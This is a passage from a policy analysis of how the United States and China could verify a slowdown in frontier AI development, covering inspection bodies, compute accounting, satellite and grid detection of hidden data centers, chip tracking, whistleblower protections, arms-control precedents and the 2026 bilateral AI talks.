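A UN body would have the broadest authority, but the UN would have to build it almost from nothing. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, lists the properties of training runs and the size of computing resources among the claims verification could cover. Both the United States and China can veto Security Council action, so a UN finding against either might have few consequences.

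Harack and colleagues consider a neutral country one of the best places for the checking computers. They expect the host to gain little power over either side, especially if several countries had such facilities. But neutrality doesn't guarantee security. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments around the world for decades while American and West German intelligence agencies secretly owned it. With that precedent, China would have good reason to want its own engineers in the building.

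An audit firm could start sooner, and there is a partial precedent. In 2022, when Chinese companies risked being expelled from American stock exchanges, China let American regulators inspect files in Hong Kong that accounting firms held on those companies. But the files covered listed businesses rather than a state's computing, and the regulators worked for a foreign government. A private firm that also wanted contracts in China would face pressure not to report a violation there.

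A joint secretariat in a neutral country seems the most promising choice for an arrangement between China and the United States, because neither government would have to trust the host or the other side's staff. It would also fit past practice, since the parties to two-country arms control treaties have nearly always checked each other directly. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* recommends starting with direct government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing to set up an international inspectorate.

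The secretariat would need methods that experts from both countries had helped develop. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors, discuss how the two countries could do this research jointly. They do not claim that the methods are ready, and say that officials and companies would need to help test them.

The secretariat would also need a procedure for failed checks. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of steps that reveal progressively more information and end with a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. A state would know from the start which secrets it might have to reveal to show that it hadn't cheated.

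### What would it cost?

The direct costs look affordable for a large developer. Peigné and colleagues estimate that their system would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run, mostly because repeatable training is slower. Storing the parameters of a 405-billion-parameter model after each of 100 training steps would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data center. These figures exclude the cost of producing the proofs.

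A neutral data center with 2,000 H100s would cost about $160 million at the same price per chip as Huawei's Horinger site. It could repeat up to 0.1% of the work done by 2 million similar chips, far more than the random checks require. Extra security would raise the price, but probably not enough to deter China or the United States.

Engineering time is scarcer than money. Peigné and colleagues expect specialized verification chips to take six to ten years and a first version of their own system to take three. Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of skilled people and funding.

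The most sensitive information a report could expose may be the announcing state's development schedule. If a report showed thousands of chips moving from user requests to experiments, a rival could guess that a new model was coming. Delaying the report would protect this information but also delay any warning. The 10,000 chips in the example could pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days, long before a quarterly report arrived. It would be better for the state to hand over hashes every day and for inspectors to test samples within days, while the detailed totals stay sealed for a year.

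This exposure would harm a cheating state more than an honest one. A state that had stopped frontier training would have no large run to reveal, although its companies would still want to protect their smaller projects. Agreeing to prompt random checks could therefore be a costly signal even if the accounting itself was cheap.

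## How could outsiders rule out a hidden program?

Inspectors, monitoring hardware and compute accounts mostly cover the chips a state has declared. A rival also needs to know that there are no others. That is harder to establish, because a state can open a data center to inspectors but has no direct way to show that it isn't hiding another. Outsiders have to search for a secret program and, if they find nothing, judge how likely they would have been to find one if it existed.

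The likelihood of detecting a hidden program depends on its size. No search could rule out every hidden chip, so a rival would have to settle for a narrower claim, for example that the state has no undeclared cluster larger than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

### How much should a clean search reassure a rival?

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the state is cheating. The rival runs a search that catches a cheating state half the time and never accuses an honest one. Out of 100 such cases, 40 states would be cheating and 60 honest. The search would expose 20 of the cheats, leaving 20 among the 80 states with a clean result, so the rival's estimate should fall to 25%. If the search caught nine cheats in ten, four would remain among 64 states with a clean result, and the estimate should fall to about 6%.

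| Chance that the search catches a cheat | Estimate after a clean search, starting from 40% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 78% |
| 50% | 25% | 67% |
| 90% | 6% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 4% |

A very suspicious rival would need an extremely good search, and even a moderately suspicious one would need a fairly good search. For example, a rival that saw a 40% chance of a hidden program would need a search that catches about 83% of cheats to lower its estimate to 10%, the limit it might set if it greatly feared being overtaken.

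Several weak searches can replace a strong one if they are independent. For example, if four independent searches would each detect half of all hidden programs, and all four find nothing, the estimated chance of a hidden program would fall from 40% to 4%. But ordinary and infrared satellite images might both miss the same underground site, and then the second set would add almost nothing to the first.

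Real searches also produce false alarms. If the search that catches nine cheats in ten also wrongly flagged one honest state in five, an alarm would raise the rival's estimate of the chance of cheating to only 75%. The rival would need a way to follow up, such as a challenge inspection, before accusing anyone.

### What have satellite surveys found in China?

The largest AI data centers use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computers at Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw 1,037 megawatts, and those at Colossus 2 can draw 946. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average.

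China's largest known sites are smaller. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that four AI buildings at Horinger, one of them not yet running, have a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. They based this on the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images. The campus has nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones, but those in the north have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. In a broad search of China's main data center hubs, they found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

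Satellite images are much better for finding a large site than for counting its chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that analysts can recognize large halls, electrical substations and rows of backup generators, but cannot see the chips inside. Cottier and Bye's estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

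A search for a hidden program in China would have to sort through many data centers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has mapped more than 1,000 facilities there, including ordinary data centers as well as AI sites, with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. Horinger's 170 megawatts of running capacity is about 0.7% of that total, so a state could keep a large AI cluster in buildings that outsiders had already mapped as something else.

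Published estimates of China's total data center capacity also differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues, whose own data are for sale. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat counts of verified Chinese AI systems as lower bounds because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Any survey would go out of date quickly, since Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in under a year.

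### How small a site could escape notice?

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what is visible from outside with the time each cluster would need for two training runs at 35% of full speed. It assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Judging by Horinger, Huawei's chips need roughly twice that, so a site using them would be easier to find.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time for a run the size of Grok 4 |
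|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 8 hours | 5.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 3.3 days | 4.6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 33 days | 46 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 11 months | Over 400 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to hide them. They rely on a test in which Joshua Clymer's image-analysis software detected every data center above that size and missed all four below it. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

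Satellites could give a rival good evidence that no unconcealed site is training a model on the scale of Grok 4. But they could not verify compliance with the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed it in about a month.

A government hiding a site would make the search harder, perhaps by building underground or beside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

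### Heat and electricity

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a commercial infrared image, with a resolution of 3.5 meters, that shows where heat escapes from a Bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. But the town's best-known mine uses about 700 megawatts, four times as much as the computers running at Horinger. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because heat is difficult to mask, but they list hidden cooling systems as a way to evade detection.

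Electricity records would help narrow the search. Offices use much less power at night, while a data center's demand stays nearly flat. Cryptocurrency mines, cold-storage warehouses and some factories also have flat demand, so it gives inspectors a reason to visit a site but doesn't prove that the site is a data center.

A foreign government could obtain some grid data by spying, but China could simply provide it. Inspectors would look for large, steady loads at addresses missing from the state's list of AI sites. Because the state owns the grid companies, inspectors would have to check the data against power station output and meters they had tested themselves. They would also need another way to find sites that generate their own power.

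### Following the chips and the money

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips, which come from few factories, instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. If outsiders knew how many chips China had made and imported, they could subtract the number counted at declared sites to find how many were unaccounted for.

The starting figure for that subtraction is still very uncertain. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents has a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The gap between the two ends equals 37 sites the size of Horinger. A declaration of 2 million chips would look plausible even if the state had another million.

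Customs records can reveal particular shipments. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators could start from that discrepancy, though it doesn't prove where the rest went.

Public records show only a small part of the trade in smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, enough to buy about 400 H100s. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling into China is 290,000 H100-equivalents.

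Investigators don't have to find every shipment, though. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that outsiders have detected about 25% of the diverted computing power. If a secret program needed ten shipments and investigators had an independent 25% chance of noticing each, they would have a 94% chance of noticing at least one. They might still mistake that shipment for ordinary smuggling. A program that used only Huawei chips would not need to import any finished chips.

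Financial records have a similar gap. Banks can report suspicious payments for AI hardware, as they already do for suspected money laundering, but a Chinese ministry that bought Huawei chips through a Chinese bank would leave few traces abroad. ByteDance, the largest spender on data centers in China according to Everlyn and colleagues, is private and does not publish the accounts that American stock exchanges require of listed companies.

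China could close much of this gap by opening chip purchase records to inspectors, including those for smuggled chips. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so the government could register them without prosecuting the sellers. Owners might still withhold their records unless the United States promised not to use the register to cut off their suppliers.

### What could spies add?

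Intelligence agencies can look, without the state's consent, for evidence that no declaration would contain, such as an order to build a secret site. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors at the IAEA have often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through their own work.

Intelligence findings are difficult to share. If American agencies found nothing in China, other countries could not tell how hard the agencies had looked. If the agencies found signs of a hidden program, publishing the evidence might expose the source. China could dismiss an accusation based on secret evidence, and after the United States' mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, many governments would want to see proof.

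A closed state could make foreign surveillance easier without giving anyone access. Wasil and colleagues suggest commitments like those in American-Russian nuclear treaties, which prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites. China could also promise not to cover cooling equipment at large industrial sites or build data centers underground. An honest state would lose little by making such a promise, and the promise would make an unexplained roof over a cooling plant a violation that others could see from space.

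### Would anyone inside the program talk?

Developing frontier AI has usually involved hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to the first version of Google's Gemini. A secret data center would also need builders, technicians and suppliers, some of whom might notice that it was missing from the state's declaration.

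Even a small chance that each person will talk can add up. Suppose 300 people know about a program, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling a foreign government within a year. The chance that at least one does is 95%. If fear of punishment reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance that at least one tells falls to 26%. At that lower rate, it is 5% if only 50 people know.

People in a closed state don't decide independently whether to report a hidden program, because they all face the same police. The state could also choose people it trusted and tell each of them as little as possible. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

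Ordinary whistleblower protections would be of little use in China. An American who reports securities fraud can receive 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and can sue an employer who retaliates. A Chinese engineer could not rely on a court to stop the state from punishing them or their parents. Encrypted messages offer limited protection too, since the state might have compromised the engineer's phone or put a camera in the room.

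Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings that would hide who had spoken:

1. The state sends relevant employees, at intervals, to a building that the foreign verifiers have secured.
2. Every visit lasts the same time, so a long conversation does not identify a whistleblower.
3. Each employee reads the state's claims about their own work and can say privately whether they are true.
4. The verifiers ask only questions that both sides have approved, and nobody may hand over models, data or code.

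Verifiers could check interviewees against published papers and social media to make sure the state had not sent impostors. An impostor could also reveal the deception. Employees unwilling to report anything might still contradict each other, although Baker and colleagues are unsure how well interviews would work against a loyal and carefully prepared group.

These meetings would conceal who spoke, but the information might give the person away. If only 12 people knew the location of a secret site and inspectors arrived there the next morning, the state would have 12 suspects. Inspectors could reduce the danger by waiting and by choosing some other visits at random, so that a visit based on a tip did not stand out. But waiting would give the state more time to finish a training run.

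Employees who might reveal a hidden program need protection for their families before they speak. Baker and colleagues list asylum as a possible incentive, but it is little help to an engineer whose children remain in China. In 2002 the UN Security Council authorized inspectors in Iraq to take witnesses and their relatives abroad for interviews, but the inspectors had not used this power when the war began in March 2003. Such a power would work better as a routine invitation to many employees, because a request for one named family would mark them as informers.

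Rewards can also attract false reports. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi who sought asylum in Germany, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used it to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers only after independent evidence confirms what they say. Other governments could also wait for that confirmation before accusing a state of running a hidden program, but they would have to protect the whistleblower's family before then.

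### Would letting researchers leave be a signal?

A closed state could let its AI researchers travel freely or emigrate with their families. Any state that did this would risk losing talented people to foreign companies, but a state with a hidden program would also risk having them reveal it, so it would have more to lose.

In the example with 300 insiders, suppose free travel raised each person's annual chance of talking from 0.1% to 0.5%. The chance of at least one disclosure in a year would rise from 26% to 78%. A rival that was initially 40% confident the state was cheating would lower its estimate after a year without a disclosure, to 33% if borders were closed and to 13% if they were open.

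Letting researchers travel abroad doesn't help rule out a hidden program if the state keeps home everyone who knows about it. A rival would need its own list of leading researchers and engineers, drawn from papers, patents and company websites, to see who never traveled. Someone who stopped publishing and turned down every foreign invitation might be working in secret or might have retired. Private interviews could help tell which.

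Emigration would be better evidence than short trips abroad. A researcher who attends a conference while their family stays at home is still under the state's control. A family that has settled in another country is much safer, though it may still have relatives at home. If enough specialists left, the state would also need longer to resume frontier development.

Refusing to open the borders would be weaker evidence of cheating. An honest government might restrict travel to protect commercial secrets or to stop American companies from recruiting the country's best engineers. Ending free travel after allowing it would be a warning sign, much like expelling inspectors.

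### When computing power stops being a good guide

Most of these searches look for large amounts of computing power, but a secret program may become able to spread its computing power across smaller sites. Developers can already divide some training between data centers. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Sixteen sites of that size would have about as much computing power as Horinger, but each would draw only about 5 megawatts if it used H100s, which is below the level at which satellites can reliably detect a site.

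A cheating state that spread the work across several sites would have to move data between them and employ people at each one, and it would still need 80,000 chips. Chip records and whistleblowers would therefore remain useful even when satellite images did not.

Better algorithms are harder to counter because they reduce the total number of chips a program needs. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a search that could rule out a project today might miss an equally capable one in two years. The rival would have to improve its search methods every year to stay as confident.

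A state can also get more out of a model it already has by running it longer on each problem, or by generating many answers and keeping the best one. This uses computing power but requires no new training run, so a cap on training would not limit it. The state can then use the best answers for further training. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover inference and post-training as well as pre-training.

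A rival that monitored only training compute could correctly conclude that China had stopped large training runs, yet miss that Chinese AI was still improving. To detect that progress, it would also have to test the models China released and ask researchers what the unreleased ones could do. Neither method would reveal much about a model that only a small, secret group used.

### Would a civilian slowdown bind the military?

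An announcement that Chinese companies have slowed their work could be true even if military laboratories have not. The order to slow down might apply only to civilian developers, or the government might interpret "frontier AI" to exclude defense work. A rival should ask which institutions the order covers before looking for violations.

The line between civilian and military AI is hard to draw in China. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, describes a national plan to combine civilian and military AI capabilities. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. A few dozen chips could not support a frontier program, but the purchases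 show why a list of civilian companies would not be enough to rule out a hidden one.

Outside searches are also weakest at military sites. Satellites can photograph them, but the armed forces can keep their purchases secret and punish leaks more severely. China would probably not let foreign officials interview military engineers in private.

Inspectors could limit the uncertainty without entering a military base by accounting for China's chips. If they knew how many chips China had made and imported, they could subtract the civilian ones they had counted, and the remainder would be the most that military laboratories could have. The accounts would need to be very accurate, because a 5% error in a national total of 2 million H100-equivalents could leave 100,000 uncounted, enough to train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in less than six months.

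## Why might the state refuse to open up, and the rival refuse to be convinced?

An honest state may have good reasons to keep inspectors out, and its rival may stay suspicious no matter how much the state reveals. Both problems have blocked arms control agreements before. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws on that history to argue that the two problems would make each other worse in AI.

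### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have tried to explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary, a government needs to see enough of its adversary to judge whether the adversary is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach a deal, even if both would honor it.

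In the earlier worked example, an honest state gained 10 if its rival slowed, a cheating state gained 25, an exposed cheat lost 40, and a state lost a flat 4 by hosting inspectors. Suppose the loss from hosting instead rises with the inspectors' chance of finding a secret program, because better access also reveals more secrets.

| Value of secrets lost per 10 points of detection | Detection rate that deters a cheat | Honest state's net gain at that rate | Its net gain if the rival insists on 90% |
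|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 42% | 1.7 | −8 |
| 3 | 36% | −0.7 | −17 |

The deterrent rate gets lower further down the table because a cheating state also gives away secrets. In the bottom row, an honest state would lose more in secrets than it gained from the slowdown, so it would refuse inspections. The rival therefore couldn't tell from a refusal whether the state was cheating.

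How much an inspection gives away depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles in fixed silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain valuable trade secrets. Daley thinks this helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no international verification system, although governments also disagreed about export controls and defensive research.

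AI data centers fall between these cases. They are large and need a lot of power, but the same chips may serve chatbot users, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. To check that a training run stayed below a cap, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. Daley notes that the answers could also reveal how quickly the state can mobilize computing power, where it has shortages and which sites do military work. Inspecting a building full of switched-off chips would reveal much less.

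Secrecy can also hide weakness. Nikita Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that Western inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which might have encouraged an attack. China may have a similar reason to keep others from counting its chips. Published estimates of its stock are so uncertain that an exact count would be valuable intelligence. Washington could take a low number as evidence that its export controls were working, and a high one as a reason to look harder for smugglers.

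Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports might together show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computers are. The rival could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI, so a cautious government would have to consider what they might reveal then.

### What a closed state could lose at home

An inspection report on a closed state would be an official account that its government had not written. Inspectors in Chinese data centers might find smuggled chips, corrupt purchasing or computers used for censorship. The United States would have embarrassing secrets too, but its reporters and courts already expose some of them. If inspectors publicly contradicted a Chinese official, the government would have to suppress the story or explain it. Keeping the reports confidential would reduce this risk, but other countries would then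 have less evidence for judging a dispute.

Chinese law would also discourage cooperation. The 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of spying to cover documents and data related to national security. An engineer who answered an inspector's question might fear prosecution later, even if the government had approved the visit. The state would probably have to give staff written immunity before inspectors could rely on their answers.

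The security services would have their own reasons to resist. An officer's superiors are likely to punish him for letting a secret out, but not for delaying a visit. The services can also tell political leaders that a site is too sensitive to open, and few outsiders could challenge them. Xi Jinping could overrule them, but he would depend on them for information about the danger.

Civilian regulators might be too weak to push back. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that some Chinese regulators lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. It offers a more hopeful precedent in the civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries but have still provided technical checks. However, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civilian plants to offer for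 IAEA inspection. An AI rival would want access to sites China had not chosen.

Inspections could also make the leadership look weak. Chinese schools teach that foreign powers forced humiliating treaties on the country from the 1840s onward, and critics could easily compare American inspections of a Huawei data center to those treaties. Officials opposed to inspections could add that Libya and Iran made concessions and were attacked anyway. Reciprocal inspections would be easier to defend, because state television could show Chinese inspectors at a data center in Memphis.

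Most of these domestic costs are about the same for a cheating state as for an honest one, so accepting them would not prove much about a state's honesty. They are a reason to design inspections that embarrass the host as little as possible.

### Who decides when the evidence is good enough?

Instruments can measure how likely a violation is to go undetected, but a government must still decide how much of that risk to accept. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, which treats "adequate" verification as partly a political choice.

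The negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963 are a good example. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three visits a year. Washington asked for seven, down from about 20. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. They never resolved these disagreements, and the treaty they signed that August did not cover underground tests.

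Science could not settle how many visits were enough. Suppose there were 20 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test. Three randomly chosen visits would have a 15% chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 35% chance. No seismologist could show that 35% was adequate and 15% was not, because that depended on how much one secret test would matter and on what the Soviet Union would lose if inspectors found it.

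Opponents of a test ban could also point to ways of hiding a test, such as muffling the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but Daley notes that its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and other evidence the test might leave. Opponents assumed that evasion would be easy, supporters emphasized how hard it would be, and both could cite technical work.

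In a debate about AI, each side would have even more estimates to choose from. An American senator who opposed a deal could cite the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixtyfold a year, while a supporter could cite the threefold estimate. They could also argue about what size of hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, and how soon. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

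American officials have used a more practical standard. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. Under that standard, the rival would have to decide how large a training run would be dangerous and how many months' warning it needed, but it would not have to find every run above 10^24 FLOP. The two sides might still disagree about what counts as militarily significant.

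A rival might also prefer to remain unconvinced, because accepting that China had slowed would put it under pressure to slow down too. A rival that did not want to slow down could demand a 90% detection rate, which an honest state would refuse in two of the three cases in the table, and then cite the refusal as grounds for suspicion.

The United States has shown some of this reluctance. In September 2026, Trump said he was wary of new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Daley accepts that verification cannot create an interest in restraint. If a leading country expects a small advantage to become permanent, it has little reason to accept monitoring.

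### How secrecy and doubt feed each other

Daley imagines a modest agreement between the United States and China. Neither country would have to cap its training runs, but each would have to declare any run above an agreed size in advance and let the other monitor it. Both might want this if they feared being surprised more than they hoped to surprise the other. Even so, Daley thinks talks could become trapped in a loop:

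1. The announcing state fears espionage, so it restricts what monitors can see.
2. The restrictions leave its rival less certain that it is complying.
3. Politicians and officials in the rival country use the uncertainty to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

AI could improve monitors' analysis, which would help them find hidden training runs but also help them extract secrets from the same data. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement less likely. AI could also speed up algorithmic progress, which would make the agreed threshold obsolete sooner and lead the rival to ask for more information.

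The loop is a plausible argument, but nobody can test it on an AI agreement yet, and in one nuclear case the opposite happened. The United States long demanded very intrusive inspections for the treaty that would ban intermediate-range missiles. The inspections would be reciprocal, so when the Soviet Union accepted them in principle in 1987, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their own factories and asked for less. An American government that had to open its own AI data centers would probably think harder about how much access it needed.

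Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to reveal whether the state is complying without revealing its other secrets. The inspected state must be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya tries to make this possible with fiber splitters that give China a copy of everything a network tap sends. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but accepts that nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a determined government. No treaty device could stop intelligence agencies from combining its reports with what they learned elsewhere.

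Another remedy is to test objections before they can derail negotiations. Teams would try to evade the proposed checks under conditions both sides had agreed on, and other teams would repeat the tests. All the teams would disclose their funding and publish an uncertainty range with each result. A panel with security clearances could keep the details of the most sensitive methods secret and release only the conclusions. Anyone who later demanded more access would have to point to evidence from the tests. This would work only if both governments trusted the panel, which could be as hard as agreeing on inspectors.

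Such testing can begin before a treaty exists. An international group of seismologists worked for two decades on methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. Daley recommends much shorter cycles for AI, perhaps starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

Daley also wants an agreed response to violations. If monitors detect a forbidden run only after the state has copied the finished model, the rival learns of it too late for the warning to be useful. Evidence would have to arrive during training, followed by a quick challenge procedure and penalties that increase in stages, from extra inspections to loss of market access.

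### Should one side move first?

A closed state could begin with a small step of its own, exchange matching steps with its rival, or wait for a full agreement.

| Order | What the announcing state risks | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small unilateral step | A little secrecy or computing time | The rival ignores it |
| Matched steps | One step's worth of disadvantage | One large violation gains more than all the remaining steps are worth |
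| Full agreement | Little until both sides sign | Talks last longer than the technology stays the same |

Matched steps limit what either side can lose, an argument Thomas Schelling made in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose, for example, that a mutual slowdown is worth 10 to each country, while cheating during the other's slowdown is worth 25. If they divide the slowdown into ten equal steps, each step is worth 1 to a country that cooperates and 2.5 to one that cheats. A country that cheated on the first step and was caught before the second would end with 2.5 instead of 10.

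Cheating would be worthwhile only in the last two steps. If both sides knew which steps were last, each might plan to cheat then, and expecting this could undermine cooperation in the earlier steps too. They would do better with an open-ended arrangement or a penalty held in reserve. The calculation also assumes that monitors check each step before the next begins and that no single step is decisive. A secret training run that produced a huge military advantage would violate the second assumption.

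In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined and carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987. The openness that came with the moratorium proved more useful. In 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists from a private environmental group install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in a Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them agree on how to monitor an older treaty.

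### What if the first mover is behind?

A state that trails its rival has more to fear from pausing alone than the leader does. Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by about seven months on average. If China paused for six months and the United States did not, the gap might grow to 13 months, less whatever China learned from American publications. If both paused, the gap would stay at seven months, and China would be agreeing to remain second. A shared limit would be more attractive to the trailing state, because it could keep working until it reached that limit.

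The rival also gains less from such a pause. An American government that already felt safely ahead would see little reason to pause in response, and might suspect that China had run short of chips. A Chinese pause would be more valuable if the gap were narrower. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with 15% earlier in the year. Those scores cover only models that companies have released, and models with similar scores can differ greatly in ability.

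A narrower gap also makes China less willing to stop. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) notes that countries do not usually agree to slow down just as they are catching up. A unilateral pause would therefore be most convincing when China had the strongest reason not to pause.

Small steps that do not affect the race avoid much of this problem. For example, China could let foreign engineers test monitoring devices at one ordinary commercial data center, with very little effect on its competitive position. If the United States did the same, both countries would learn how the devices worked before either had to rely on them. China could stop the tests if the United States did not reciprocate.

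### What did the two governments agree on in 2026?

Official talks on AI between the US and China resumed in 2026 after a gap of more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue when they met in Beijing in May (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In July, AI developers asked for tools to pace automated AI research, which put verification on the agenda in Washington. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies supported the request, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, wanted Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement on pacing after their September meeting.

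The US and Chinese governments chose something more modest. They held their first AI talks in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House did not define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

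The warning channel addresses a real danger. Security experts from both countries had warned that if an AI system interfered with nuclear command networks, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). But the channel does not verify anything. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

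Accident reports could provide some evidence of a state's honesty. Suppose American intelligence had already discovered an accident at a Chinese laboratory. If China reported it promptly and accurately, Washington would have a reason to take China's next report more seriously. Silence would have the opposite effect. Such tests would be rare, and a state could report its accidents honestly while still hiding a training run.

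The next round of the dialogue was due in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterward that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account mentions only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither account describes a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised round took place. The accounts also do not mention a slowdown, inspections or any way to check the military promise.

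Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese customers rent. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The timing would have strengthened any Chinese official's argument that cooperation would bring no relief from export controls. The rule also makes it riskier for China to offer chips held abroad as a deposit, because it shows that Washington may restrict access to them for other reasons.

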